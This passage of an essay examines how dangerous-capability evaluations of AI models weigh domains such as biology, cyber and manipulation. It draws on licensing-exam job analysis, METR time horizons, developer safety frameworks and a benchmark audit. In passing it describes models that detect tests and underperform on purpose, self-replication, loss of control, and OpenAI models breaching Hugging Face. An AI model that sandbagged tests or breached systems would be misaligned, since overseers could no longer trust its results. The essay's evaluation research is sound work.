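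The board also tried a single question about how relevant each area was to the doctor's practice. In all three specialties, the answers correlated at about 0.9 with the product of criticality and frequency, and the board decided to ask only about relevance in future. For general paediatrics, however, relevance had a correlation of 0.90 with frequency and only 0.10 with criticality. Weights based on relevance would reflect how often doctors meet a problem but barely reflect the harm of not knowing about it. The product probably has the same defect there, since it correlates so closely with relevance. Frequency had five levels and criticality only three, so frequency could affect the product more.

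Two other findings call for caution. Fewer than 7% of the 77,599 general paediatricians the board invited completed the survey. The board also had doctors rate the relevance of individual questions in its regular online tests, and in three subspecialties those ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.48 with the survey ratings for the matching areas. People who think a domain matters may not find the particular questions in it relevant. An AI team that asks experts to rate "biology" therefore learns little about whether its biology tasks are the right ones.

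Many boards skip the survey and rely on a panel alone, which is cheaper. Wyse and Babcock (2018) compared panel judgments with survey results in three medical imaging professions in *A Comparison of Subject Matter Experts’ Perceptions and Job Analysis Surveys*. They surveyed random samples of practitioners about a total of 394 tasks and received 2,244 usable replies. Before showing the results to five panels of five to eight experts, they asked each panel whether at least 40% of practitioners were responsible for each task, the usual cutoff for including it in the examination. They then asked the same question about 80%.

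The panels' answers matched the survey poorly. At the 40% cutoff, no panel did better than a person who answered yes for every task. Across both cutoffs, only one of the ten sets of answers agreed with the survey more than 80% of the time and also beat that strategy. The great majority of the experts' errors were underestimates of how many people did each task. In one profession, the panel's list of imaging procedures at the 80% cutoff would have been over 40% shorter than the survey's.

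Yet where Wyse and Babcock had two panels from the same profession, they gave the same answer for 77% to 87% of tasks. The panels shared a mistaken picture of the profession, perhaps because, as Wyse and Babcock suggest, panel members more often work at advanced hospitals and have to guess what happens elsewhere. The survey is the better guide because its results correlated at just over 0.8 with records of the procedures billed to public health insurance.

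The study asked who does each task, not how much the task matters. Four earlier studies found high correlations between panel and survey ratings, some of them on importance or criticality, although Wyse and Babcock object that averaging the ratings could have hidden disagreements. Measurement Research Associates, a consultancy, concludes that practitioners may be the best judges of frequency and experts may be better on criticality, but that different methods can produce very similar results. The evidence therefore shows that experts can agree with one another and be wrong, but not that they misjudge importance. *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* makes the related criticism that researchers have mostly inferred the accuracy of such ratings from agreement.

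Statistical refinements only partly solve the problem of turning ratings into weights. A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2, but nobody has shown that it means twice as much. Spray and Huang (2000), in *Obtaining Test Blueprint Weights from Job Analysis Surveys*, addressed this with a Rasch rating scale model, which estimates each task's position on a continuous scale from the pattern of ratings. Differences on that scale are meaningful, but it has no natural zero, and percentages need one. Suppose three tasks score −1, 0 and 1. If the analyst adds 2 to each score, the weights are 17%, 33% and 50%. If the analyst adds 4, they are 25%, 33% and 42%. The model makes better use of the ratings, but the analyst still has to decide how far apart the weights should be.

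Raymond (2018), in *Integrating Competency Modeling with Traditional Job and Practice Analysis*, warns that survey respondents tend to rate most broad qualities, such as leadership or collaboration, as very important whatever the job. He recommends tying each quality to specific activities. Respondents asked whether "deception" or "autonomy" matters in an AI suite would probably also say yes, which would do little to help weight those domains.

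### Why an AI model has no job to analyse

A licensing examination protects the public from people who can do too little, while a dangerous-capability suite protects it from models that can do too much. An examiner therefore wants a fair sample of ordinary work, since a nurse who is bad at common tasks will harm many patients. A dangerous-capability tester wants to measure the abilities that remove a bottleneck to causing harm, even if a worker would use them for only a few minutes a year. Raymond describes job analysis as a record of what a competent worker typically does at present, which is not quite what this tester needs to know.

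There is also no obvious job to analyse. Testers could borrow lawful occupations, such as virologist, software engineer or penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their own networks), but the formula would then use how often people in those jobs do each task. A virologist may spend far more time on routine cultures and paperwork than on anything an attacker would find difficult, and the formula would weight the examination accordingly. Penetration testing is much closer to the harm that worries testers, so a suite built from occupations would represent cyberattacks better than biological ones, for reasons unrelated to their importance.

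Dangerous-capability evaluations also have no equivalent of practitioner surveys. Wyse and Babcock could correct their panels because thousands of people do medical imaging and insurers keep records of it. Very few people have attempted a mass-casualty biological attack, and those who succeeded cannot be randomly sampled. Recording what models do in ordinary use would not help, because that mostly reflects what their users ask for.

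Tasks change slowly in most professions, but exam outlines still need updating. In 2017, the American Board of Pediatrics began shortening its content outlines from as many as 150 pages to eight or ten, and one advantage was that shorter outlines need less maintenance as medicine changes. An AI model's tasks can change in a day, when someone connects it to a laboratory robot or a bank account. The same model may write a school essay in one conversation and search for software flaws in the next, so its makers cannot list its duties the way an employer lists an employee's.

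The deeper difficulty is interpreting the score. An examination samples a small part of an occupation, and the examiner infers that a candidate who passes can do the rest. This works reasonably well for people because their abilities are correlated and because examiners can assume candidates have many skills without testing them. Staneva and colleagues cite a review of German vocational training in which 60% of assessment instruments targeted skills specific to the occupation, 24% general skills such as reading and mathematics, and 9% social skills. Examiners can test the general skills lightly because candidates have been through school.

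The assumption that someone who passes a written examination also has related practical skills does not hold for AI systems. Staneva and colleagues note that an AI system's success on one task does not imply a general ability that would carry over to another. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 scored 83% on a written neurosurgery examination, against an average of 74% for human candidates. A human with that score has probably spent years in operating theatres, but GPT-4 could not physically perform surgery. AI biology tests show a similar gap between performance on written protocols and performance in the laboratory.

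Some of the most worrying abilities belong to no occupation. An examination tests one person, but anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model. If each copy has a 1% chance of completing an attack and the attempts are independent, 300 copies have a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, the copies would often fail for the same reason, which would lower that chance, and someone would need a way to tell which attempt had worked. Even so, a model may be dangerous at a success rate that would fail a human candidate.

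Self-replication has no human counterpart either, so there are no practitioners to ask how often they do it. People do carry out some of its parts, such as renting servers and setting up software, and a tester can compare a model with them on those tasks. But no occupation shows how much those parts should count towards a judgement about self-replication as a whole.

Human candidates always know when they are sitting an examination, and examiners expect them to do their best. A model that can tell a test from real use might do worse on purpose or behave better than it otherwise would. Because this ability affects whether results in every other domain can be trusted, it is better to treat it as a check on those results than to give it, say, 10% of a combined score.

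### Borrowing occupations anyway

The OECD tried occupational examinations in its project on AI and the future of skills. Its earlier assessments had used literacy and numeracy tests, and experts disagreed about how general a machine's ability had to be for it to pass. Tasks from certification examinations looked more concrete. The OECD chose 13 tasks from German and American examinations in six occupations, including welding a joint, giving a manicure, moving a partly paralysed patient into a wheelchair and emailing a manager about customer complaints.

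Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that in July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated their confidence that existing AI and robotics could do each task in these examinations. No machine took the examinations. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven of the 12 agreed that machines could do four of the tasks and could not do five others, but the remaining four had no such majority. One expert's average over all the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%. These ratings predate most of today's systems and are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

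Kalamova found that tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings. One asked for a three-dimensional computer model without saying whether the object was a cup or a car, which may have made it look easier than it was. In a second study that September, experts rated each capability a task required, using 18 categories from the consultancy McKinsey, but found the categories unclear and the scales ambiguous. Vague wording could distort danger ratings too, since an expert who reads "assist with a cyberattack" has to imagine the target, the tools and the user.

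The OECD's project has since moved towards comparing AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes an index that does this in nine cognitive, social and physical domains, where a small gap suggests that AI is close to meeting an occupation's requirements. A tester could in principle draw up the same kind of profile for a harmful act and look for requirements that a model newly meets. But someone would have to work out the requirements of an attack from other evidence, whereas occupational databases already list those of a job such as dental assistant.

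OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses occupations on a much larger scale. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At release, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for GPT-5.2.

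OpenAI based GDPval's weights on pay, choosing the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector and giving each the same number of tasks. Total wages are a sensible guide to economic value but not to danger, because virologists earn a negligible share of national income and no sector's accounts include the harm an attack would do. A dangerous-capability suite that used the same rule would leave out most of biology.

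The blind comparison would transfer much better. Specialists could judge whether a model's laboratory plan was as good as an experienced colleague's, without knowing who wrote each one. They would need to look at the best plans as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one that works. A dangerous-capability suite could take the detailed task description and the pass mark from the OECD's work, which gives a plain human standard. Neither project offers a way to decide how much weight biology should get relative to cyber.

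### Human working time as a common unit

Even if occupations cannot supply the weights, they might supply a unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The unit is attractive because a cyber task and a laboratory planning task that each take a person four hours can seem equal.

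METR fits a curve with two parameters to the results. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

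In January 2026, METR published a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, written by a main author on the original time-horizon paper. The first limit is precision. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is about 11 times the lower. If a threshold were set at eight hours, it would be well inside that range, and the result could not show whether the model had crossed it.

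The human baseline is uncertain too. METR's testers were skilled professionals, but the best engineers would have been faster. METR left out failed attempts when calculating task times, although a person who gives up on a task after ten hours shows that it can take longer. When several people finished a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times; the arithmetic mean would have been about 25% higher. These choices do little harm if METR makes them consistently, but they matter more if one team times biology tasks with graduate students and another times cyber tasks with leading specialists, because tasks that take an hour in each domain may not be equally difficult.

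Horizons also differ widely between domains. METR's main results cover software and research tasks. Its follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. According to the note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A single figure for a model therefore depends heavily on which domains the tasks come from, and also on how METR chooses to weight the tasks.

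For dangerous capabilities, the 50% standard is hard to defend. An attacker who can easily retry may care about tasks that the model completes 1% of the time. With k = 1, the curve would put the 1% horizon at 99 times the 50% horizon, but few suites could check that extrapolation. METR warns of the same weakness at high success rates, where measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

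Above all, time measures labour rather than harm, so it has the same limit as the uplift ratio when testers compare domains. Human effort can also be a misleading measure of how difficult a task is for a model. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. Testers also cannot time people on tasks that nobody could do lawfully or safely. Human time is useful for tracking progress within a domain, but testers need another basis for weighting domains against each other.

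### When models outgrow the tasks

AI evaluation suites saturate quickly, meaning that the best models soon pass nearly all the tasks. According to METR's note, time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. That paper had only about 170 tasks, and METR was running short of tasks that took people more than two hours. METR had no human timings for most of these longer tasks, so it had to estimate how long they would take.

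Replacing the tasks solves one problem, but models tested on different versions are then not strictly comparable. On 29 January 2026, METR released an updated version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 320 minutes instead of 289. That 11% rise is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but it came from changing the test. The update also helped only briefly, and by May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

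New versions of a suite can also change domain weights, because extra cyber tasks raise cyber's share of a pooled score, as in the suite of 100 tasks. If the team adds harder cyber tasks because models pass nearly all the old ones, the score also falls for every model that finds the new tasks difficult, and a reader might conclude that models have become less dangerous. Licensing boards rarely face this problem, because next year's nurses are about as able as this year's and the exam blueprint keeps the content steady.

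One remedy is the task family, a template from which a program creates many instances. A cyber family might vary the layout of a network and the flaws in it. A model cannot pass a new instance simply by remembering an old answer, and the team can make more whenever it needs them. But instances of one family resemble one another, so they provide less information than their number suggests. A standard approximation is

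effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of instances, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Five families with 20 instances each make 100 tasks. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 9.5 independent ones. METR's warning about diversity applies here, since a thousand variations on the same network may never include the kind of obstacle that would stop a model. The team should also average within each family before combining them. Otherwise, the easiest templates to vary will get the most weight.

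Another remedy is to keep some tasks in every version as anchors, as examination boards do with questions. Suppose an older model passed 70% of version 1 and a newer model passed 50% of version 2. The versions share 20 tasks, of which the older model passed 10 and the newer one 16. Version 2 must be harder, since the newer model did better on the shared tasks but had a lower overall score. The odds of success on the anchors rose fourfold, from 1:1 for the older model to 4:1 for the newer. If the same rise applied throughout version 1, the newer model's odds there would be 28:3, compared with 7:3 for the older model, which is a success rate of about 90%.

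That estimate rests on 20 tasks and on the assumption that the newer model improved equally at everything. If the anchors are mostly programming tasks and the model improved mostly at programming, 90% is too high. Each domain therefore needs its own anchors. They have to stay secret, because a model trained on them will look stronger than it is. They also stop being informative once every model passes them. With horizons growing sixfold in nine months, an anchor may stay useful for only a few versions.

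AI testers have one advantage over examination boards because a stored model stays the same, while last year's nursing students have graduated and learned more since. A team can therefore run an old model on the new version of the suite and measure directly how much harder the tasks are. This works only while the developer keeps the model available, and only if the model passes enough of the new tasks to give a useful score. When both conditions hold, retesting old models seems a better basis for comparison than anchors alone.

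Testers could also define a task by its harmful outcome and ignore how a person would do it. The OECD's first survey went partly in this direction by asking experts to consider the final product, whatever steps a machine took to reach it. A cyber task might be to gain control of a simulated power network by any route. Such a task doesn't have to come from an occupation, and it remains a sensible test if models find methods that no human would use. It also allows for many copies of a model, since a tester can check whether any of 300 attempts produced the outcome. The severity of an outcome, which people can debate, is also a better starting point for a weight than how often somebody does a task at work.

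Scoring by outcome has a drawback, which is that it gives little warning. A model that completes nine of ten necessary steps scores zero, the same as a model that completes none, and the next version may score 100%. Partial credit would distinguish the two models, but a model could then earn a high score from the easy steps alone, as with AISI's self-replication tasks. In biology, testers would also have to use a harmless stand-in for the outcome. Defining tasks by outcome is still the most promising of these remedies for dangerous-capability evaluations, provided that testers report the difficult steps separately and choose steps based on a threat pathway instead of a job description.

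## How developers and regulators choose domains

Testers who define a task by its harmful outcome, or take its steps from a threat pathway, must first decide which outcomes and pathways matter. The large developers record that decision in their safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks.

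Eleven of the twelve developers cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks (counting Cohere, whose framework names malware). Six cover automated AI research, and six cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA cover unlawful discrimination.

Nearly all frameworks include biology and cyber, but this is only modest evidence that they should. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, the first one appeared that September, and later companies could read it before writing their own. Experts can also agree with one another and still be wrong, as the medical imaging panels were.

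### Three frameworks side by side

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks, and the domains have changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve companies' documents for SaferAI, a French non-profit. The table combines their findings with METR's. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

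| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Version 2 (April 2025); OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3 (February 2026) replaced version 2.2 |
| Domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | In version 2.2: CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
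| Basis for choosing | Five published criteria | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm | The most likely and consequential threat models |
| First weapons threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | In version 2.2: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and deploying CBRN weapons |
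| Notable change | Dropped persuasion in 2025 | Added harmful manipulation in 2025 | Newer weapons thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons |

A framework can include a domain without letting its test results trigger any action. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it. Google DeepMind sets capability levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but describes them as exploratory and does not tie them to any rule about acceptable risk. Even if testers spend months on such a domain, it will influence a release decision less than a domain with one quick test and a firm threshold.

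### OpenAI's five criteria and the loss of persuasion

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing domains. Since April 2025, it has put a risk on its main list only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm, and measurable, meaning that testers can build evaluations that track it. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be net new, meaning that people could not already do the same thing with older tools, and the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable.

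OpenAI lists a risk only if it meets all five criteria, in effect scoring each criterion 0 or 1 and multiplying the scores. It also keeps a second list of capabilities to research, including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The rule mixes evidence about the test (the second criterion) with evidence about the harm (the third), which are best kept apart. As a result, a severe danger that nobody can yet measure stays off the main list. Cohere similarly says it leaves out self-replication and nuclear risks because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" (quoted in Stelling et al.). This approach has a practical justification, since a threshold that nobody can measure will either never trigger or trigger arbitrarily. But, as with the biology tests, the better remedy is to improve the measurement.

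Persuasion is the best-known example of a domain that a developer has dropped. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI left it out of the 2025 version and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind, which had access to much the same research, added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

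Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't explain which criteria its excluded risks fail. Persuasion might fail the last criterion, because manipulation campaigns usually work slowly and other people can answer them. Or it might fail on measurability, because an experiment that shifts opinions for a week doesn't reliably predict effects on an election. Better experiments should return persuasion to the list if measurement was the obstacle, but not if the obstacle was that the harm is slow.

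### Weights hidden in the wording of thresholds

None of the three companies assigns percentages to its domains, but the wording of their thresholds makes them easier to trigger in some domains than in others. Two details in the wording account for much of this difference.

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Stelling and colleagues read as a comparison with whatever already exists. Suppose novices complete a harmless stand-in task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 15% of the time with other companies' current models, and 18% of the time with a new model. The uplift ratio is 3.6 against the 2021 tools and 1.2 against the current models. The same result could reasonably trigger safeguards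 under OpenAI's wording but not under Meta's.

A moving baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach each time a rival releases a stronger model, even if the total danger is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic account for competitors differently. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both frameworks (version 2.2 in Anthropic's case) that allow the company to consider how much risk it adds to what others have already released. OpenAI uses a different baseline for its top threshold for AI self-improvement, which is reached when a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

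A developer's definition of severe harm can also weight biology against cyber. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If those two harms are equally bad, one death corresponds to $10 million. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which implies something nearer $100 million per person. Biological attacks mainly kill people, while many cyberattacks mainly cost money, so OpenAI's definition makes it relatively harder for a purely financial cyberattack to count as severe. Neither company offers its figures as an exchange rate or has defended them as a weight between the two domains.

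### Two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. According to the text METR quotes, a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* describes the Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal.

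On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. It had begun taking precautions in August, when it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all of the model's agentic work for risky actions, and paused internal projects that did not meet the stricter security rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

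OpenAI also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to both the cyber threshold and the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models other than Astra.

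Astra's cyber result was enough to trigger the stricter rules, whatever the model scored in biology or AI research. A weighted total could have hidden that result. OpenAI later rated the larger GPT-6.2 model Critical in cybersecurity and High in both other domains. If High counts as 1 and Critical as 2, the average is 1.3, which is closer to High. A company that acted on the average would need safeguards before release but not during training.

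Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 the same month shows the same structure within one domain. Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The model's cyber results could not have changed either finding. Two thresholds also give more information than a single score. They separate help with known weapons, which a novice needs, from help with novel ones, which a well-equipped laboratory may want. The two kinds of help call for different protections because different people would use them.

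OpenAI's choice to act in August, before it had a firm result, also affects the domain weights. If a company tightens its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it will act sooner in domains with weak tests, because those tests rule out very little. Poor measurement can therefore keep a risk off OpenAI's list under the five criteria, but it makes precautionary safeguards more likely for risks already on the list.

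### Do developers explain their choices?

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains, and most give no reason for including some risks and leaving out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for documenting why they excluded a risk. No company published a probability or severity score for the threat pathways behind its tests.

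Companies scored from 0% to 75% on whether they give priority to the most severe and probable risks. Cohere scored highest on this criterion but had the lowest total score, 8%. It describes assessing the likelihood and severity of each harm and rates them from low to very high. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability. This formula resembles the job analyst's product of importance and frequency, and if NVIDIA uses short rating scales, it will compress rare catastrophes in the same way. Stelling and colleagues also found no link between the formula and NVIDIA's threat scenarios.

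The companies did even worse at looking for risks that nobody has named yet. None scored above 10% for having a process to discover new domains, such as letting testers explore a model without a fixed list. A framework that only refines its existing categories will leave such risks untested.

SaferAI's scores are based on what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with careful private analysis and a short public document scores badly. The assessors judged whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Each total is an average of four equally weighted areas. Meta (21%) finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but Google DeepMind would be ahead if risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, counted for more than about a third of the total and the other three areas shared the rest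 equally. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked at a wider range of evidence.

The finding about prioritisation doesn't depend on those weights, though. A reader can check it by opening the frameworks and looking for the reasons.

Developers have arguments for staying flexible. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies differ in their resources, expected model capabilities and release plans, so one method will not suit everyone. It accepts any method that rigorously connects the evidence to a conclusion about safety. For example, a small company whose models lag well behind the leaders may reasonably skip expensive trials.

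OpenAI's rewrite gives the argument some support. The Free Press Journal reports that much of the Preparedness Framework dates back to 2023 and that OpenAI is revising it as its models approach or cross the thresholds. People who wrote thresholds for models that did not yet exist were bound to get some of them wrong. (OpenAI was still using the same three categories when it released GPT-6.2 in November.)

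A company has the most to gain from moving a threshold when its model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but outsiders had no way to tell.

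Companies have a stronger case for keeping their test methods flexible than for leaving their choice of domains unexplained. A company can remain free to replace a weak biology test and still publish a paragraph on why it tracks biology and not persuasion. The uncertainty that Microsoft cites is a better reason to revise that paragraph often than to omit it. If the company later changes a threshold, a dated note giving the old wording, the new wording and the reason would help readers tell whether it
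corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

### The European list and the government institutes

In the European Union, developers have less freedom to choose. The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which regulators identify mainly by the amount of computing used in training. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with industry and civil society. The Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

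- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. To help, the Code lists possible sources of risk under three headings. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as carrying out AI research. Propensities are how it tends to behave, such as making things up. Affordances come from the setting in which people use it, such as the tools it can access.

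The Code assigns no weights to its four risks and requires a separate assessment of each. A company that has signed it therefore can't avoid assessing one of them for the European market by removing it from its own framework. OpenAI, for example, signed the Code and has to assess harmful manipulation for that market, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk, according to the text that METR quotes, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Astra has reached Critical, the top tier of OpenAI's framework, in cybersecurity, so OpenAI seems to need a new tier above Critical unless it uses different tiers in Europe. The rule is sensible because once a model has reached the highest tier in a domain, the tiers can no longer be used to detect further progress.

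California's Senate Bill 53 takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders a commitment to enforce, but it may also lead companies to promise less.

Government testers also choose their own domains. CAISI mainly covers two of the EU's four risks, weapons and cyber offence, while AISI's wider programme comes much closer to covering all four. A developer tested only by CAISI would therefore need other evidence on manipulation and loss of control to satisfy the Code. The institutes' coverage differs because their remits differ, so CAISI's narrower focus does not mean the United States has found manipulation to be harmless.

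### An audit of 194,955 benchmark questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from popular public benchmarks into the Code's categories. They wanted to find out which of the Code's concerns these benchmarks would cover if companies used them to comply.

The researchers first checked public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of those and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 very hard questions. The largest of the six is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The other four cover social bias, common sense, difficult reasoning and popular misconceptions.

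A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question by which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The results depend on whether each question or each benchmark gets equal weight. The middle column below shows the question counts as a share of the whole collection, and the last column shows the average of the percentages from the six benchmarks.

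| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 | 54% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 29% | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 19% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1% | 12.4% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capability | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
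| Evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The figures most often repeated from this audit, 61.6% and 31.2%, are category averages. A question can belong to several categories, so the averages for all 22 add up to about 136%. The shares also vary widely between benchmarks, with questions about hallucination ranging from 7% of the bias benchmark to 93% of TruthfulQA, the benchmark on misconceptions.

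The ranking of categories also depends on whether questions or benchmarks are counted. Bias ranks second by number of questions, because a single benchmark has over 54,000 of them, but third when every benchmark counts equally. The harmful-use category rises from 1% to 12% entirely because of Humanity's Last Exam. The judge put 1,852 of that benchmark's questions in this category and exactly the same number under hallucination, which seems implausible because the benchmark consists largely of academic problems in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. More likely, the judge attached a standard set of labels to most of the questions. The human check included only 30 questions from this benchmark.

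The audit also appears to include questions from outside MMLU's test. The test has about 14,000 questions, but the audit counts 115,700, which matches the full download. That download includes nearly 100,000 practice questions that MMLU's creators took from other sources and supplied for training. If the audit included these, they make up about half of its 194,955 questions, though developers do not use them when they report an MMLU score. This affects the averages across benchmarks less than the raw counts, but MMLU's own percentages may still be off.

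The check against human experts also reveals little about the rarest categories. The whole collection has only 17 CBRN questions, so a random sample of 597 would contain an average of 0.05 CBRN questions. The agreement scores are therefore based almost entirely on common categories such as hallucination and bias. Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even with a reasonable amount of error. They are probably right for these six benchmarks, because a test of common sense, for example, is unlikely to include questions about self-replication.

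They also estimated coverage of the Code's four named risks at 88% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the team made its own assignments and counted every question on hallucination or bias as a manipulation question. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The CBRN figure comes from 3,396 questions, of which only 17 test CBRN capability. Manipulation may therefore need more tests nearly as badly as the other three risks, despite its 88% coverage figure.

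Even with accurate labels, a count of questions would be as rough a guide to emphasis as a count of tasks. It also includes questions that touch on a subject only incidentally. Prandi and colleagues concede that this is true of most of the 88,648 MMLU questions classified under hallucination. The questions were placed there because the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

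The zeros for evading oversight, self-replication and AI research are the audit results that have been overgeneralized the most. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports them as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but the audit covered six general benchmarks, none of them built to measure dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio's tests, although OpenAI and Anthropic report using the SecureBio tests. The collection also lacked AISI's self-replication tasks and METR's research engineering tasks, which test two of the three supposedly empty categories. Prandi and colleagues know that such specialist testing exists, but they object that much of it is confidential and that no public standard requires it, which leaves regulators unable to compare companies' evidence.

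## What expert ratings show

A count of benchmark questions shows where test writers have put their effort. To decide where the effort should go, a team could ask experts, as index builders and licensing boards do. Several groups have surveyed experts on AI risk since late 2024. Their results are useful, but most of the surveys asked questions whose answers cannot be converted into domain weights.

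### Four ways to ask for a weight

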